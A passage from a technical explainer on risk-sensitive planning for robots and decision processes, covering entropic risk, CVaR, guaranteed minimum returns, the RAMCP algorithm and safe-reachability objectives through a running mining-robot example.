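- Translation: adding a guaranteed amount $c$ to the return adds $c$ to the score.
- Scaling: multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Diversification: $\rho(G_1 + G_2) \ge \rho(G_1) + \rho(G_2)$, so combining two risks never makes the total look worse than the parts.

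A risk measure that satisfies all four axioms is coherent. CVaR and EVaR are coherent, but VaR fails only the last axiom. The other entries in the table follow from the formulas.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation | Scaling | Diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
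| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two of these failures could mislead a designer. A free ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. With $c = 0.1$ it scores −80, so a mean-variance planner would reject it.

Suppose two robots follow policy A at separate deposits with independent ore. Each has a VaR of 50 at the 10% level. The chance that at least one fails is 19%, so the VaR of their joint return is only 50, half the sum of their individual VaRs. A manager who assessed each robot separately would understate the fleet's risk.

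### What the mining robot does

The table gives each policy's score at three entropic coefficients and three CVaR levels. Policy B makes one safe attempt and then mines for type 1. D makes two safe attempts before sensing, E makes one before sensing, and F senses first.

| Policy | Entropic, β = 0.03 | Entropic, β = 0.08 | Entropic, β = 0.12 | CVaR, worst 50% | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 10% |
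|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0 | 26.9 | 19.0 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 35.6 | 28.8 | 23.5 | 28 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 33.2 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 25 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| D | 32.3 | 24.5 | 20.2 | 24 | 10 | 6.25 |
| E | 29.8 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| F | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

To find where the entropic choice changes, let $x = e^{-25\beta}$. The planner minimizes the expected value of $e^{-\beta G}$, which is $0.9x^2 + 0.1$ for A, $0.6x^2 + 0.36x + 0.04$ for B and $x$ for F. Apart from the trivial tie at $x = 1$, A ties with B at $x = 1/5$ and B ties with F at $x = 1/15$. The robot therefore gambles at once for $\beta$ below $(\ln 5)/25 \approx 0.064$, makes one safe attempt first for $\beta$ between that and $(\ln 15)/25 \approx 0.108$, and senses first for larger $\beta$.

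No constant penalty for a wreck could make B the unique optimum, but entropic risk does so over a range of coefficients. That range does not correspond to a failure probability. Because entropic risk violates the scaling axiom, rescaling the returns can change which policy is optimal for a given coefficient. With $\beta = 0.08$, the robot follows B and has a 4% chance of failure. If the price of ore falls by half, every return halves and the coefficient has the effect of 0.04, so the robot follows A and fails 10% of the time. If the price instead rises by half, the robot follows F and never fails.

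CVaR's level does not depend on the units, and it at least looks like a probability. Here the choice switches from A to F at the worst 20%, where both score 25. That threshold is twice A's failure probability only because F earns half as much as a successful gamble. The switch comes at the 60% level with EVaR and at 10% with VaR, so a level chosen for one measure means little for another.

No setting of entropic risk or CVaR selects C, although C cannot wreck the robot and has a much higher mean than F. Both measures depend only on the return, which is lowered by delay as well as failure. An owner who mainly fears a wreck would also have to add a penalty for it to the reward.

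### How planners compute these scores

The exponential has a property that makes entropic risk easy to optimise: it turns a sum into a product. Without discounting, the planner can define $W(s)$ as the smallest achievable expected value of $e^{-\beta G}$ from state $s$ and write a multiplicative version of the Bellman equation:

$$W(s) = \min_a \; e^{-\beta R(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s')$$

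Rewards already earned multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so the planner can ignore them when choosing. For processes of finite duration, Howard and Matheson used value iteration, which applies a recursive equation backwards from the last step. For infinite duration, they developed a policy iteration procedure, which repeatedly improves a stationary policy until no change helps.

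CVaR has no equation of this kind on the original states. It also violates the independence axiom behind the reward hypothesis. Policies A and F both have a CVaR of 25 at the 20% level. If a fair coin first decides whether the robot follows the policy or receives 50, the CVaR rises to 37.5 with A but stays at 25 with F. The ranking of two policies can therefore depend on a branch that the robot never enters.

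Adding the reward earned so far to the state solves this problem. The planner fixes a target $z$ and keeps track of how much it still needs, updating that amount after every step by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - r_t}{\gamma}$$

For a fixed target, minimising the expected shortfall is an ordinary planning problem on the larger state. The planner then searches over targets for the highest CVaR. With a target of 50, the robot's best policy is A, whose expected shortfall of 5 gives a score of $50 - 5/\alpha$. With a target of 25, F has no shortfall and scores 25. A's score is higher when $\alpha$ exceeds 20%.

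The same method handles threshold objectives, which maximise the probability that the return reaches a given level. If a robot needs a return of at least 10 and misses once, it needs 20 from then on, which it can secure by sensing because sensing brings 25. A robot that started out needing 20 needs 40 after the same miss, so its only reasonable option is to gamble, even though it holds the same belief as the first robot. The method adds a continuous state variable, and according to Hau and colleagues, this has led many researchers to consider it inefficient.

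When states are hidden, the agent may not know how much reward or cost it has accumulated, in which case it needs a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the running total. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2017) shows that a risk-sensitive POMDP becomes a fully observed MDP with an extended state space, and gives conditions under which an optimal policy exists. Planners can approximate a general utility function with straight segments, which keeps the value functions manageable but introduces some error.

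Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham study the threshold version, in which the planner maximises the probability that the total cost stays within a limit, in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* (2016). They treat observed and unobserved costs as separate cases. Their search-based algorithm was faster and scaled better than earlier ones on their test problems. The mining robot's costs are observed, which is the easier case, because it can always see whether it has mined the ore.

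### Discounting makes caution fade

Discounting interferes with the multiplicative equation. If the return is $r_0 + \gamma G'$, where $G'$ is the return from the next step on, then

$$e^{-\beta(r_0 + \gamma G')} = e^{-\beta r_0}\, e^{-(\beta\gamma) G'}$$

The coefficient is $\beta\gamma$ at the next step, $\beta\gamma^2$ at the one after that, and so on towards zero, so the planner becomes less cautious as time passes.

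This is why policy B can be optimal for the mining robot. At $\beta = 0.08$, the robot is at first too cautious to gamble. After one failed safe attempt, its belief is unchanged, but the effective coefficient has dropped to 0.04, which is below 0.064, so the robot gambles.

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, handle the change of coefficient by giving the value function its own risk level at each time step:

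$$V_t(s) = \max_a \; \rho_{\beta\gamma^t}\big(R(s,a) + \gamma V_{t+1}(s')\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the random next state. Since the coefficient shrinks towards zero, the planner loses little by treating everything after some distant step as risk-neutral. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh use this to approximate the best policy in polynomial time. The same method also works for EVaR, whose formula lets the planner search over $\beta$.

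The method computes the chosen objective correctly, but caution still fades over time. Whether this is a defect depends on what the discounting represents. If ore obtained later is worth less money, a gamble over it has smaller stakes and deserves less caution. But if the designer discounts only to keep the sum finite, or if the harm is an injury, there is no good reason to accept greater risks later.

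Recursive entropic risk keeps the caution constant. It applies the same coefficient at every step instead of once to the total return:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta V(s')} \Big)$$

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the recursive version always has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, whereas the non-recursive version can produce plans that are not time-consistent. For example, if a mining robot used the non-recursive version with a coefficient of 0.08 and replanned with that same coefficient after every miss, it would keep postponing its gamble and end up following C.

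Under the recursive version, the robot switches directly from A to F at a coefficient of $(\ln 9)/50 \approx 0.044$. As with a constant penalty, B is never the unique best choice. The recursive score no longer describes the distribution of the total return, so the coefficient is even harder to explain to the person who has to choose it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) use the recursive definition for agents that must learn the transition probabilities from data.

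### An error in a popular CVaR algorithm

To avoid tracking accumulated reward, Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to track a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Their method starts from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the next state is $s$, and let $\zeta_s$ be the share of the bad tail that falls in that state. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_s / p_s}(G \mid s)$$

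where the shares add up to 1 and $\alpha \zeta_s \le p_s$. An adversary divides the tail among the states, and each state then has its own risk level. Chow and colleagues inserted a maximisation over actions inside the sum, and many later algorithms did the same.

Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that this step is wrong. In their counterexample, the agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first state, it can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, its return is always 10. The designer wants the best CVaR at the 50% level.

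The cautious policy returns 0 half the time, so its CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half of outcomes consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the average is −14. The true optimum is therefore 0, but the algorithm outputs 4.

The algorithm reports too high a value because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary has divided the tail. The policy actually comes first and determines which outcomes are the worst. The adversary's best division gives the first state a share of 0.6, which makes that state's risk level 60%. At that level, the gamble and the certain 0 both have a CVaR of 0. A solver that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble reports a value of 4 for a policy whose true value is −14, so the policy looks safer than it is.

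A finer grid of risk levels does not help. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that, for this reason, are not optimal as claimed, and point to an application in motion planning for automated vehicles. They also show that a similar decomposition for EVaR can be wrong even for a fixed policy. The decomposition works for VaR because VaR is a supremum over the shares, and swapping the order of two maximisations does not change the result.

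The available fix is to return to accumulated reward, which Hau and colleagues confirm is unaffected. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) suggests that the risk-level method itself is unlikely to be fixed, at least in a way that keeps its main attraction, solving for every starting level at once. In the paper's example, a single policy that was optimal for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level.

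### CVaR as a limit on a separate cost

So far CVaR has scored the return itself. A designer can instead record harm as a separate cost and limit its tail, which turns the model into a multi-objective one. With $K$ for the total cost of one execution and $b$ for the budget, the planner maximises $\mathbb{E}(G)$ subject to

$$\min_u \Big( u + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\max(K - u,\,0)\big)\Big) \le b$$

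The left side is the average cost over the fraction $\alpha$ of executions with the highest cost. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for such a limit, that a policy can satisfy a limit on overall average cost by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe executions.

For the mining robot, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on the probability of a wreck. If a wreck has a cost of 1 and a probability $p$ no greater than $\alpha$, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is $p/\alpha$. A CVaR budget of 0.5 at the 20% level therefore limits that probability to 10%. Like a limit on average cost, a CVaR limit differs from a limit on the probability of failure only when harm can recur or vary in size.

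*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a CVaR limit on a mobile robot. The robot learns in simulation to reach goals in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds 1 to the run's cost, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the run. The CVaR limit requires the average cost of the worst 10% of runs to be at most 10.

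Their method, VIA, adds the remaining cost budget to the robot's state, as in the accumulated-reward approach. Each run starts with a budget of $u$, an estimate of the cost that only 10% of runs exceed. VIA raises $u$ when too many runs exceed it and lowers it when too few do. He and colleagues compared VIA with five other methods built on the same learning algorithm, TD3, and with TD7, an extension of TD3. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and tested it on ten fixed pairs of start and goal.

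| Method | Limit during training | Runs that reached the goal | Runs with a collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | none | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

VIA did best, and He and colleagues credit the CVaR formulation. The table supports that only weakly, because the other two CVaR methods collided far more often than RCPO, which limits only the average. The algorithm's quality seems to matter at least as much as the choice of constraint. Comparing VIA's results at different limits gives stronger evidence for CVaR. Collisions fell from 12% to 10% and then to 1.7% as the limit narrowed from the worst 90% of runs to the worst half and then to the worst 10%.

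He et al. do not report the CVaR that any method achieved, so it is unclear whether VIA stayed within its limit. An average cost of 1.52 allows a worst-10% average of up to 15.2, above the budget of 10. VIA also adjusts its penalty multiplier using the sum of $u$ and the average cost, which is only a proxy for CVaR.

After training, He and colleagues computed the range of actions that each policy could take under small sensor errors, and checked a sample of those actions for collisions. VIA passed this check at 99.1% of the states they examined, and RCPO at 97.4%. Unconstrained TD3 passed at 98.4% even though it collided in 15% of its runs, so the check is a poor substitute for counting collisions. In 500 trials with a physical robot in a laboratory matching the simulated layout, VIA's collision rate rose to 8%.

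Estimating a tail from experience is difficult. VIA trains on 70 runs between updates of its limit, so the worst 10% consists of only seven runs. Chemingui and colleagues note that the policy also keeps changing during training, which shifts the distribution of costs while the algorithm is estimating it. Their method, SteinGate, compares the observed costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe, instead of fitting the tail. When the two distributions differ too much, it stops improving the reward and only reduces cost. SteinGate counts every run that exceeds the budget as equally bad, so it loses the information about severity that distinguishes CVaR from a limit on the probability of failure.

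## A guaranteed minimum return

CVaR averages over the worst outcomes, so a policy can have an acceptable score and still produce some very bad returns. A rescue team that sends one robot into one building may want a promise about that single run. A guaranteed minimum return provides one, because the planner maximises the mean only over policies that can never return less than a floor $t$. With $\Omega_\pi$ for the set of executions that policy $\pi$ can produce, the problem is

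$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}(G \mid \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \inf_{\rho \in \Omega_\pi} G(\rho) \ge t$$

The infimum is the policy's worst-case value. Chatterjee and colleagues call the whole problem guaranteed payoff optimisation. One of their motivating examples is a self-driving car whose designer gives crashes a very low payoff. A suitable minimum payoff then excludes every policy that could lead to a crash, however much this lowers the average payoff.

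A guaranteed minimum is easier to explain than a risk coefficient because it is in the same units as the return, such as money or time. It also depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it still holds if the model's probabilities are wrong.

### The commuter's deadline

*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) introduced the idea of combining a guarantee with an average, under the name "beyond worst-case synthesis", for fully observed problems. It models the environment both as an adversary that may make any possible move and as a random process with known probabilities. The agent's strategy must keep the result above a threshold against the adversary and also do well on average under the random process.

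One example is a commuter who has to reach work within an hour for an important meeting. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling takes 45 minutes and reliably meets the deadline. The commuter can improve on cycling by trying the train first and going home for the bicycle if the train is delayed three times in a row. This plan takes about 37 minutes on average and never more than 58. It requires memory because the commuter has to count the delays.

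For problems of this kind, where every step has a positive cost until the agent reaches a target, Bruyère and colleagues first add the running cost to the state and delete every state from which the agent cannot guarantee reaching the target by the deadline. Every strategy in the reduced model meets the deadline, so the planner can then minimise the average cost without considering the deadline again.

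### Which actions the floor allows

Chatterjee and colleagues follow the same order for discounted returns and hidden states. Their method tracks the remaining distance, which is the return that the rest of the execution must provide. This distance starts at $t$, and after each step the planner subtracts the reward from it and divides the result by $\gamma$, as with the CVaR target.

The planner compares the remaining distance with the future value, the highest return that the agent can guarantee from now on. The future value depends only on the set $B$ of states that are still possible. Their probabilities don't matter, because a worst case counts an unlikely state as fully as a likely one. If $B_{a,o}$ is the set of states that remain possible after action $a$ and observation $o$, the future value $L$ satisfies

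$$L(B) = \max_{a} \min_{o} \Big( r(B,a) + \gamma\, L(B_{a,o}) \Big)$$

where the minimum covers only observations that can actually occur. This is the Bellman equation with the average replaced by a minimum, as if an adversary chose each observation. Chatterjee and colleagues solve it before the agent starts, by setting $L$ to 0 everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly. For the mining robot, the first round gives a value of 100 once the robot has mined the ore, the second gives 50 when it knows the type, and the third gives 25 when it does not. After that nothing changes.

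The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, although often only a small share of them can arise. The planner can also stop early. When rewards are never negative, each round's values never exceed the true ones, so a planner that stops early may reject a minimum return it could have met, but it will never accept one it cannot meet.

An action is allowed if, for every observation that could follow,

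$$r(B,a) + \gamma\, L(B_{a,o}) \ge \text{remaining distance}$$

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a policy guarantees the minimum return if and only if it always chooses allowed actions. The planner can therefore check a requirement on entire infinite executions one step at a time.

### Floors for the mining robot

While the robot does not know the type of ore, sensing guarantees a return of 25. Safe mining guarantees 12.5, because the robot can still sense after a miss, but the discount factor of 1/2 halves that return. Mining for a particular type guarantees nothing. The remaining distance to the minimum return doubles after each miss, because the robot has earned nothing and later returns are discounted by half.

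| Floor | Remaining distance at each decision | Best policy | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A: mine for type 1 at once | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 5, then 10, then 20 | D: safe mining twice, then sense | 37 | 6.25 |
| 12 | 12, then 24 | E: safe mining once, then sense | 35 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 20 | F: sense first | 25 | 25 |
| above 25 | above 25 | none | – | – |

With a floor of 5, the robot may try safe mining when the distance is 5 or 10, but must sense when it is 20. With a floor of 12, one miss raises the distance to 24, after which the robot must sense. With a floor of 20, it must sense immediately. If the floor is above 25, no action is allowed even at the start.

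The belief stays the same after every miss, so the robot needs to know the remaining distance to tell when it must sense. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the belief and the remaining distance together are enough to choose optimally.

The best mean falls unevenly as the floor rises. Any positive floor, however small, excludes the gamble and reduces the best mean from 45 to below 37.5. Raising the floor from there to 12.5 lowers the mean by only about 2.5 more, but going beyond 12.5 lowers it by another 10. Many floors also select the same policy. A designer who asks for 7 gets policy E and its guarantee of 12.5, so there is no reason to ask for less than 12.5 in that range.

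As with CVaR, no floor selects policy C (safe mining until it succeeds). Any positive floor rules out C because of its possible delays, and a floor of 0 permits the gamble, which has a higher mean return than C.

A floor on the return can also permit damage that the designer meant to prevent. Suppose the robot moves on to a second deposit after its first safe attempt succeeds. It has already earned 50, which is far above the floor of 5, so every action is now allowed and the planner will choose the gamble. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the penalty for a wreck large enough to bring the total return below the floor, no matter how much the robot had already earned.

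### Why rewards must be observable

The method requires the agent to know how much it has earned. Formally, any two states that produce the same observation must give the same reward for the same action. The mining robot meets this condition.

A planner can underestimate the guaranteed return if it minimizes past and future rewards separately. Suppose that a robot's first action yields a reward of 10 on type 1 ore and 0 on type 2, while its second yields 0 on type 1 and 20 on type 2. The robot observes neither reward. With a discount factor of 1/2, its return is 10 for either type. But the planner would combine the past reward of 0 from type 2 with the future reward of 0 from type 1, calculate a minimum return of 0, and wrongly reject a required minimum of 10.

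Underestimates of this kind are safe, and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that their method can still use them when rewards are hidden. But they show that computing the exact future value is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which is to decide whether some sequence of given numbers has a discounted sum exactly equal to a target. Nobody had found a general algorithm for that problem.

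They also left open whether an algorithm can find the exact best mean under a floor, even in a fully observed MDP. The problem is hard when the floor is below the best guarantee available, because the agent then has slack that it can use early or late. In *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) study the remaining distance to the threshold, which they call the "gap value". They show that the gap can take only finitely many values before the result is certain if rewards are whole numbers, the threshold is a fraction and $1/\gamma$ is a whole number.

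With a floor of 5, the robot's distance can grow from 5 to 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160 while it earns nothing, and past 200 no sequence of rewards could make up the shortfall. Bertrand and colleagues use this to compute the exact maximum probability of reaching a threshold in a fully observed MDP. The same approach should also handle a floor plus an average in such models. However, it allows only discount factors such as 1/2 and 1/3, and planners commonly use values like 0.95.

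### Searching among the allowed actions

Chatterjee and colleagues adapt POMCP, a planner for large POMDPs, to maximise the average return. Before each real action, POMCP simulates many possible futures from the current belief. It records the average return of each action in a tree of histories and uses these averages to decide which branches to explore next. When time runs out, it takes the action that has the highest average return.

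G-POMCP extends POMCP by also storing the set of possible states and the remaining distance to the floor at each node of the tree. It chooses only allowed actions, in simulation and in reality, so the floor holds however short the search is. More simulations improve only the mean return, which converges to the best achievable while respecting the floor. POMCP represents a belief by a sample of states, which can miss rare ones, but G-POMCP updates the set of possible states separately and exactly, so the guarantee still holds.

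Chatterjee and colleagues tested G-POMCP on standard problems, including Hallway, where a robot finds its way through a grid with walls and traps, and RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks to sample. They measured the preparation needed to compute future values and the average time to choose each action, on a six-core computer:

| Problem | States | Preparation | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
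| Tiger | 7 | under 0.001 s | under 0.009 s |
| Hallway | 2,039 | 2.02 s | 1.308 s |
| RockSample | 10,207 | 184 s | 0.816 s |

A second per action is acceptable for a slow robot but too long for a car in traffic. The preparation takes longer, but the designer does it only once for each model.

The loss of average return differed between problems. In RockSample, the mean stayed around 15.7 for floors up to 6 and dropped to 11.3 for floors above 6.5, a loss of 28%. In a version of Hallway where traps spin the robot around, the mean fell steadily from about 7,137 with a floor of 0 to about 6,161 with a floor of 5,150, a loss of 14%. The Hallway figures are rough because some floors may have had as few as 20 runs. In the mining problem, the mean was about 44.7 with no effective floor, around 36 for floors from 1 to 12, and 25 for floors above 12.5. These mining figures agree well with the exact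 values.

### One improbable outcome

The main objection to guaranteeing a minimum return is that one possible outcome, however improbable, can rule out every useful policy. Bruyère and colleagues themselves call their strategies "strongly risk averse", because the strategies avoid any result below the threshold, regardless of its probability or what must be given up to avoid it.

Suppose the mining robot's sensor gives a wrong reading once in a million uses. Both types of ore then remain possible after any reading, so mining for either type could wreck the robot. Safe mining could fail on every attempt. The highest return the robot can guarantee therefore drops from 25 to 0, which makes every positive floor infeasible. If the designer then sets the floor to 0, the planner chooses policy A, so a one-in-a-million sensor error leaves the method unable to prevent a 10% chance of a wreck.

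Most realistic models contain some failure like this, since sensors misread and motors fail. The designer could restore the guarantee by deleting the sensor error from the model and explicitly assuming that the sensor works. This is often reasonable, but someone still has to decide which events are improbable enough to delete, and that amounts to setting a probability threshold informally.

For discounted returns, a floor that holds with probability 1 also holds on every execution. Bertrand and colleagues show that if a discounted sum ends up below a threshold, this is already certain after finitely many steps. Any finite sequence of events that can occur in the model has a positive probability, so a policy that can fall below the floor does so with positive probability.

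For long-run averages, a minimum guaranteed in every possible outcome differs from one guaranteed with probability one, because an infinite run of bad luck can violate the first even though its probability is zero. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) treats these two guarantees separately, along with a third that must hold only with a given probability. The payoff is averaged over short stretches of time, so a power station cannot meet a daily average by producing all its electricity in one hour. Gaba and Guha find that deterministic strategies are enough for the first two guarantees, but the third generally requires randomisation.

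### A floor that holds with a stated probability

Chatterjee, Elgyütt, Novotný and Rouillé answered the objection for POMDPs in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*. The designer now chooses a floor $t$ and a risk limit $\alpha$, and the planner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}(G \mid \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(G < t) \le \alpha$$

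With a floor of 5 and a risk limit of 5%, the mining robot can choose between A and D by a fair coin toss. Its return is then below 5 in 5% of executions, all of them wrecks, and averages 41. The best policy earns about 41.03. It replaces D with three safe attempts followed by mining for type 1, and chooses A a little less than half the time. The best deterministic policy within the limit is B (one safe attempt, then mining for type 1), which earns 39. As the risk limit rises from 0 to 10%, the best mean return rises continuously from 37 (D) to 45 (A). The faulty sensor no longer matters much, because it causes D to fail less than once in six million executions.

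This problem reduces to a chance-constrained POMDP, in which the planner limits the probability of entering bad states. The planner first cuts off execution after enough steps that the remaining rewards barely matter. For the mining robot, nine steps are enough to keep the total error within 1. The planner then adds the step number and the accumulated reward to each state, and labels a final state as bad if its accumulated reward is below the floor, which is adjusted slightly for the cutoff.

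The existing algorithm RAO* could in principle solve the resulting problem, but it considers only deterministic policies and can underestimate their risk if it stops early. The researchers give an example in which it would estimate a risk of 1/4 for a policy whose true risk is 3/4.

### RAMCP

Their own algorithm, risk-aware POMCP (RAMCP), overestimates risk instead. It starts by assuming that the agent will certainly miss the floor, and lowers this estimate only as simulations find ways to meet it. Each decision has four stages:

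1. RAMCP simulates possible futures as POMCP does. Whenever a simulated execution meets the floor, it adds that history to a second tree, with exact beliefs and probabilities.
2. It computes an upper bound on the risk at each node of the second tree. A completed history that meets the floor has a risk of 0, and every outcome that the search has not yet found to be safe counts as a failure.
3. It treats the second tree as a small constrained MDP and solves it by linear programming. The solution gives the probability with which to choose each action, and divides the permitted risk among the observations that could follow.
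4. It draws an action, carries it out, and updates the floor and the risk limit to match the observation.

For the mining robot with a floor of 5, the bound falls from 1 to 0.4 when the search finds that safe mining can succeed. It falls to 0.1 if the robot then senses type 1 ore and mines it in a simulation, and to 0 once the same happens for type 2. After the search has found every history that meets the floor, the linear program with a risk limit of 5% assigns probability 0.47 to mining for type 1 and 0.53 to safe mining. If the robot draws safe mining and misses, its risk limit becomes 1.6%. The limit rises to 4% after a second miss and to 10% after a third, and the robot waits until then to mine for type 1.

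If the bound is still above the limit when time runs out, RAMCP takes the action with the lowest bound and can report that it has not guaranteed the requirement. The researchers prove that the probability of ending below the floor is at most the larger of $\alpha$ and the bound after the first search, so the user knows the maximum risk before the agent acts. With unlimited search time, the risk converges to a value within the limit and the mean return converges to the best achievable.

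They tested RAMCP on versions of Hallway in which the robot comes across tasks that may earn a reward or incur a penalty. The largest version had 67,584 states. The planner had 5 seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one, and they averaged the results of 1,000 executions for each risk limit. The mean return generally fell as they tightened the limit. They attribute the exceptions, which were mostly in the larger problems, to the search ending too soon. Exact belief updates took much of the available time.

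Randomisation greatly increased the average return. In the largest problem, with a risk limit of 41%, RAMCP averaged 1,166.8, while a version restricted to deterministic policies averaged 645.0. In a smaller problem, with a limit of 30%, the averages were 695.8 and 107.5. These limits are far looser than most safety requirements, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much randomisation would help at a limit of 1%.

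The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the guarantee holds in practice. The researchers write that the risk computed by RAMCP "approximates a lower bound on the empirical risk", although their theorem makes it an upper bound on the true risk. This may be a wording mistake.

Later planners built on RAMCP to handle limits on the probability of reaching a failure state. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents RAlph, which adds a learned predictor of payoff and risk so that the search need not follow every branch to the end. RAlph still solves a linear program over the search tree and updates the risk limit after each action. *Threshold UCT* (2024) omits the learned predictor and focuses on making the tree search correct and efficient.

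## Reaching a goal safely

Even with a floor on the return, a robot that collects more reward has done better. Some tasks are closer to pass or fail. A rescue robot either reaches the victim or does not, and a delivery robot succeeds if it arrives without hitting anyone. For such tasks, the designer can replace the reward with a single yes-or-no requirement that the robot reach a goal without entering an unsafe region on the way.

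Wang and colleagues, who developed this requirement for POMDPs, argue that it gives the designer direct control over the probability of success. A planner that maximises reward under a limit on cost or risk pursues the goal only because reaching it earns a reward, and the designer cannot specify how often the planner must reach it.

### Thresholds on states and on beliefs

The simplest version is reachability, which requires the agent to enter a goal state with at least a given probability. Safe reachability adds a set of unsafe states. If the designer tolerates a probability $\delta_1$ of missing the goal and a probability $\delta_2$ of harm, a policy passes when

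$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the agent reaches a goal state}) \ge 1 - \delta_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}(\text{it enters an unsafe state}) \le \delta_2$$

Setting both tolerances to 0 gives the almost-sure version. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) calls a policy that satisfies it "winning". Whether a policy is winning depends only on which events are possible, so errors in the model's probabilities don't change this as long as the model is right about which events those are.

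For the mining robot, the goal is mined ore and the unsafe state is a wreck. Policy C, which mines safely until it succeeds, is winning, as are D, E and F, which all eventually sense. Policy B (one safe attempt, then mining for type 1) needs tolerances of 5% for both, and A (mining for type 1 at once) needs 10%. C does better here than under a guaranteed minimum return because delay no longer counts against it.

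Wang and colleagues define safe reachability differently, through the agent's beliefs. They call a belief a goal belief if it gives the goal states enough probability, and a safe belief if it gives the unsafe states little enough:

$$\sum_{s \text{ is a goal}} b(s) > 1 - \delta_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s \text{ is unsafe}} b(s) < \delta_2$$

A policy is valid if every possible sequence of observations leads to a goal belief and passes only through safe beliefs before that. This definition is presented as an easy translation of the requirement on states, but the two are not equivalent.

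If the agent can never leave an unsafe state, the belief version is stricter. The overall probability of harm is an average of the final beliefs, so it is below $\delta_2$ whenever all of them are. If the agent can collide with something and continue, the belief version may be looser, because it limits the risk at each moment separately. A robot that runs an independent and unnoticed 1% risk at each of 20 steps has an 18% chance of at least one collision, although it never believes that it is more than 1% likely to be in collision. The designer can make the belief version account for this accumulated risk by adding a permanent record of any collision to the state.

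Both versions can be expressed in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about whole executions. LTL combines facts about single states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so safe reachability becomes "not unsafe until goal". *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) approximates the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy an LTL formula in a POMDP, by updating values at a selection of beliefs. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) combines the POMDP and the formula into a larger model, then looks for a reward on beliefs whose best expected value equals that highest probability. An ordinary reward-maximising planner can then be used. A robot that never leaves its charger and a robot that crashes both fail "not unsafe until goal", so maximising the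 probability of success does not distinguish between these failures. Setting separate tolerances for missing the goal and for harm does.

### One cup and two hands

Wang and colleagues support the belief version with an example in which it disagrees with the other models. A kitchen robot must take a cup from a storage area and can use either hand. The left hand gets the cup with probability 0.9 and otherwise hits the storage, which counts as an unsafe collision. The right hand gets the cup with probability 0.85, hits the storage with probability 0.1, and achieves nothing with probability 0.05. The designer wants the probability that the robot holds the cup to be above 0.8 and the probability that it has collided to be below 0.2.

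After the attempt, a sensor reports whether the hand is holding a cup. With the left hand, it reports a cup 80% of the time if the robot has one and 30% of the time after a collision. With the right hand, it reports a cup 80% of the time whatever has happened, so the report carries no information. Wang works out the resulting beliefs in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability and Quantitative Objectives*.

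| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
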